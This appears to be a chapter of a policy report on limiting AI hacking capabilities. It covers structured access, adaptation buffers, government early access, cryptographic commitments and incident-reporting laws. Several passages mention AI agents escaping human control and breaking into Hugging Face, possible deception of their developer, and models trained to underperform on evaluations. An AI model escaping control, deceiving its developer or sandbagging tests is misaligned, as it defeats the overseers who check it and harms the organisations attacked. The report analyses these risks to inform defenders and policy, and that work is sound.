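In 2022 Toby Shevlane called this kind of arrangement "structured access". The developer keeps the model on computers it controls and lets people use it through an interface. The developer can then refuse some requests, watch for suspicious patterns, ban users and give trusted researchers more freedom. Users get much of the benefit but can't copy the model or train away its safeguards.

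The arrangement gives a lot of power to whoever controls the interface. A company can raise its prices, misjudge an honest user or suddenly change the model. A government can also cut off access, as one did with Mythos 5 and Fable 5, so defenders need a backup.

Structured access also needs safeguards that stop attackers without blocking people like the investigators at Hugging Face. In June, Anthropic called this a major challenge, because attackers and defenders use the same hacking skills.

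### Adaptation buffers

None of this stops other developers from catching up. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang propose keeping dangerous AI from terrorists by tracking advanced chips, guarding model weights and building in safeguards. The AI policy researcher Helen Toner replies in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* that this can't work for long, because the cost of reaching any given level of ability falls quickly once someone has reached it. She compares this to a world in which a nuclear weapon needs less uranium every year. Inspectors could at first watch a few enrichment plants, but eventually they would have to watch anyone who owned a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

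AISI's tests give some idea of how fast the price falls. A long simulated attack on a company network cost about $85 with either of two closed Claude models. GLM-5.2, released less than seven months after the older Claude model, got about as far for $46. DeepSeek V4-Pro cost only $1.19 but didn't get as far.

The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* argues that controlling nuclear weapons was feasible only because bomb-makers need enriched uranium, which is hard to get, and that it still took decades of diplomacy and sometimes military confrontation. AI has no such bottleneck once a model's weights are public.

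Toner would instead use the time between a capability's first appearance and its spread, which she calls an adaptation buffer. She suggests two ways to lengthen it. Developers can delay *a*, the date attackers get the capability, by keeping new models private for a while. They can also bring forward *k*, the date defenders learn of the capability, by forecasting it earlier, for example by testing how much a model helps a novice with laboratory work. If a forecast comes three months before a capability appears and attackers catch up six months after it appears, defenders have nine months.

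Forecasting seems the more neglected of the two. It doesn't deny anyone a useful product, and a forecast usually needs no technical detail. But forecasts can be wrong, and after a few false alarms people would learn to ignore the next one.

A buffer helps only if people use it, and defenders made poor use of the thirty years they had to replace encryption. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) makes a similar argument, so it considers resilience, a society's capacity to adapt, as well as particular defences. Toner admits that a buffer could also disappear without notice if someone found a way to make already downloaded models much better at hacking. She doesn't expect the approach to work against AI systems that escape human control, as OpenAI's agents did.

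### Who gets early access

Giving defenders a new model first is one way to use a buffer, and it has been voluntary American policy since June 2026. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, a White House executive order of 2 June, directs agencies to work out a framework with AI developers. The director of the NSA decides, partly from classified tests, whether a model is good enough at hacking to count as a "covered frontier model". The developer can then give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners, which the developer and the government choose together, get the model.

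The 30 days of government-only access would leave partners less time to find and report flaws. Mythos Preview's 143-day head start gave them 86 days, after subtracting the 57 days a typical fix takes. If the government had used the first 30 days alone and the open model had arrived on the same date, partners would have had 56 days.

Agencies could use that time to find flaws and report them, in which case defenders would lose little. They could also keep some flaws for spying, as the NSA did with EternalBlue. The order has confidentiality rules to protect developers' secrets, but no rule for what the government must do with flaws it finds in other people's software.

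Favouritism is a harder problem. Anthropic has at least explained how it chose its partners in June. They had to meet its security requirements, and it estimated that a major attack on most of them could affect more than 100 million people. Choosing such partners is sensible because one fix at a company like Microsoft protects everyone who installs the update. But this approach does little for a small hospital running software that no large company maintains, or for a firm that nobody thinks of until it becomes a target, as happened with Hugging Face.

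The government's selection is harder to judge. *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reported on 4 August that officials planned to share the framework's details only with selected companies. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) described complaints from developers outside the group. Five weeks later, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (CBS News, 2026) reported that the framework was finished but still unpublished.

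Developers who knew the tests could train their models to do well, or deliberately badly, on them, which is a good reason to keep the tests secret. That reason doesn't justify keeping the rules for choosing partners secret. If those rules were public, a water company could apply to be a partner, and an attacker would learn almost nothing from them.

Another part of the order may help more people. It directs the Treasury and the security agencies to set up a clearinghouse to check reported flaws, prevent duplicate work and decide which patches matter most. It also directs CISA to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered models where appropriate. Maintainers who can't keep up with reports might gain more from a well-run clearinghouse than from another model that finds flaws.

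### Proving a finding without revealing it

When a developer keeps flaws private for months, everyone else has to trust that they exist. Anthropic's cryptographic fingerprints, known as commitments, partly solve this problem. The developer writes a report, adds a long random number, and runs both through a hash function like the ones described in the section on Flame. It publishes the resulting fingerprint immediately, then publishes the report and the number after the flaw is fixed. Anyone can then repeat the calculation and confirm that the developer had exactly that report when it published the fingerprint.

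The random number stops people from guessing the report's contents from its fingerprint. Suppose the report contained only the name of the faulty function in a program with 100,000 functions. Without the random number, an attacker could calculate the fingerprint of every name in less than a second and see which one matched. The developer also has to use a hash function that nobody has broken. With a broken one such as MD5, a dishonest developer could prepare two different reports with the same fingerprint and later reveal whichever suited it.

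A commitment proves only that a document existed, not that it was right. A company could commit to 100 doubtful findings and open only the ten that turned out to be correct. It can avoid this suspicion by numbering its commitments and setting a date by which it will open or explain every one. Google's zero-knowledge proof went further by letting outsiders check the central claim immediately. Both methods are best seen as ways to make a warning more believable, since neither helps anyone fix anything.

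In October 2026, the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* argued that people should ask for verifiable evidence for high-stakes AI outputs, not just trust institutions. The same standard would be useful for claims about what a model can do. An outside tester could apply it if the developer couldn't choose which results the tester reported.

### What the law requires in December 2026

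California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers who use more than 10^26 calculations to train a model, according to the copy in AGORA's database of AI legislation (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The law's strictest duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue.

These large developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. By the time they release a model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments and the results. They can leave out material for reasons such as trade secrets or public safety, but normally have to describe the kind of material they removed and why. The law also forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk, which makes developers' statements somewhat more credible. But developers can wait until the day of release to publish the summary, so it may give defenders no advance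 warning.

Large developers send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models they use internally, normally every three months. The office must keep these summaries confidential, and the public can't request them. An earlier version of the bill would have made the assessments public, according to a State Assembly note.

Summaries filed every three months can come too late to warn defenders. OpenAI's prototype began training on 7 May, and its agents broke into Hugging Face on 11 July. A company that filed summaries on 1 May and 1 August would have met the normal schedule but not mentioned the model until after the attack.

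Developers must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The term covers only deaths and injuries from stolen or uncontrolled models, harm from a catastrophic risk, and a model that deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that clearly makes a catastrophe more likely. A catastrophe means more than 50 people killed or seriously hurt, or more than $1 billion in damage. The Medicare breach hurt nobody, so OpenAI probably didn't have to report it. It is less clear whether OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face attack, because lawyers could argue about whether the agents had deceived the company.

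New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amending bill, New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, copies most of California's definitions and sends the reports to a new office in the Department of Financial Services. Developers have 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California, but the deadline applies only to incidents that meet the law's definition. They also need the new office's agreement for any reporting schedule other than every three months, whereas California lets them choose a reasonable schedule themselves. Illinois has passed a similar law, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

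The European Union's AI Act puts legal duties on developers of general-purpose models, and a code of practice published in July 2025 gives them a voluntary way to show compliance. Companies that sign the code's safety chapter give the EU's AI Office a report on the risks and protections of their most powerful models before putting them on the European market. They publish a summary only if that is needed to assess or reduce the risks. They also report serious incidents within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm, and within five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. This seems to cover cases the American states leave out, but the duties apply only if a developer sells the model in Europe, so a prototype that nobody plans to sell could escape them.

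American federal rules on testing before release are still voluntary. In May 2026 Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let the Commerce Department test powerful models, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). The June order rules out using its testing framework to create a compulsory licence. But developers still can't always release what they like. Also in June, the government used its export control powers to suspend two of Anthropic's models.

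On 29 September the heads of six companies signed an accord with President Trump, agreeing to monitor their models' abilities during training and to have an internal team, an outside auditor and a board committee check the controls. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports that Trump called the accord morally binding but that it creates no legal duties. The auditors report to the company's own board. According to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, a Senate draft from the same month would go much further by letting the government block unsafe models, but it would also override state AI laws. Depending on its wording, the bill could end California's reports on internal use before anyone knew whether they worked.

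### Do the reports reach defenders?

| Rule | Who hears about internal models | What defenders at risk receive |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Office of Emergency Services | Public report by the day of release |
| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Office in the Department of Financial Services | Public report by the day of release |
| EU code of practice | AI Office, mainly for models heading to market | Published summary, if needed |
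| US executive order, voluntary | Federal agencies | Early access, if chosen as a partner |

California can pass incident reports to the federal government and to state bodies, and New York can pass both incident reports and internal-use summaries to other government bodies. Neither state's law requires anyone to notify a company or agency that has been attacked by a model. California will publish anonymized, combined figures on incidents every year from 2027, and New York will do the same from 2028. These figures may help lawmakers, but network managers can't do much with them.

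Confidential reports are still useful. A regulator who reads about a dangerous internal model can ask questions and might alert a power company. But the regulator would have to understand the report and be willing to act on it, and an emergency office in California is unlikely to advise a hospital in Ohio.

A more useful rule would require developers to tell the owner of any system their model breaks into, as coordinated disclosure already encourages people to do for software flaws. If developers had been required to do this within seven days of discovering a break-in, Services Australia would have learned about the one on its portal at least 22 days earlier than it did. The rule wouldn't help other attackers, because only the owner needs the details.

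### How long should restricted access last?

Restricted access should last until defenders have finished the fix, but it stops protecting them once attackers can get the same ability elsewhere. Suppose a fix takes *r* days, the developer restricts its model for *T* days, and rivals catch up after *G* days. If defenders start work on day 0, the exposure window is

max(0, *r* − min(*T*, *G*)).

Extending *T* beyond *G* doesn't change the result of this formula, but it makes honest users wait longer for the model. *T* should therefore lie between *r* and *G* where possible. If *r* is longer than *G*, no restriction period is long enough.

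The table uses an assumed lead of 180 days, close to how long open-weight models have recently lagged behind closed ones in hacking. The times for the second and third fixes are illustrative.

| Fix | *r* | Latest start to finish in time | Exposure if work starts on day 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch for ordinary software | 57 days | Day 123 | None |
| Update for medical devices, installed at planned maintenance | 270 days | 90 days before day 0 | 90 days |
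| New encryption throughout a large organisation | 5 years | About 4½ years before day 0 | About 4½ years |

For ordinary software, the developer can announce the capability, tell each maker about its flaws privately, and release the model more widely once users have the fixes. The lead is long enough only for flaws reported early, because *r* starts again with each flaw. A flaw reported on day 150 would be fixed on day 207, almost four weeks late. With AISI's range of 4 to 7 months for the lead, the last safe reporting date could fall anywhere from about day 63 to day 153. A developer should plan for the early date and report the most dangerous flaws first, since finishing early does little harm.

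Medical device manufacturers need a warning before the model is ready. If early tests during training suggest that the model will be good at hacking, the developer could warn them and the relevant agencies then, even if it has no flaws to report. Manufacturers could schedule maintenance earlier, and hospitals could take devices off the open internet, which might take weeks instead of months. The developer should also restrict the model for the full 180 days, because ending the restriction on day 100 would leave devices exposed for 170 days instead of 90.

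180 days is about a tenth of the time needed to replace encryption. Private notice to a few partners can't solve this, because thousands of organisations have to replace theirs. They need a public warning years ahead, which can leave out the attack method if a general replacement exists. Restricting the model still gives them a little more time, but how exposed anyone is depends mostly on when the replacement started.

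A new disease can be worse, because defenders may have no replacement to install and may not know when, or whether, a vaccine will work. This gives a developer a much stronger case for never releasing the weights of a model that would help someone make such a disease. Rivals may still build models with the same capability, so governments would have to use the delay to strengthen other barriers to an attack, such as screening DNA orders.
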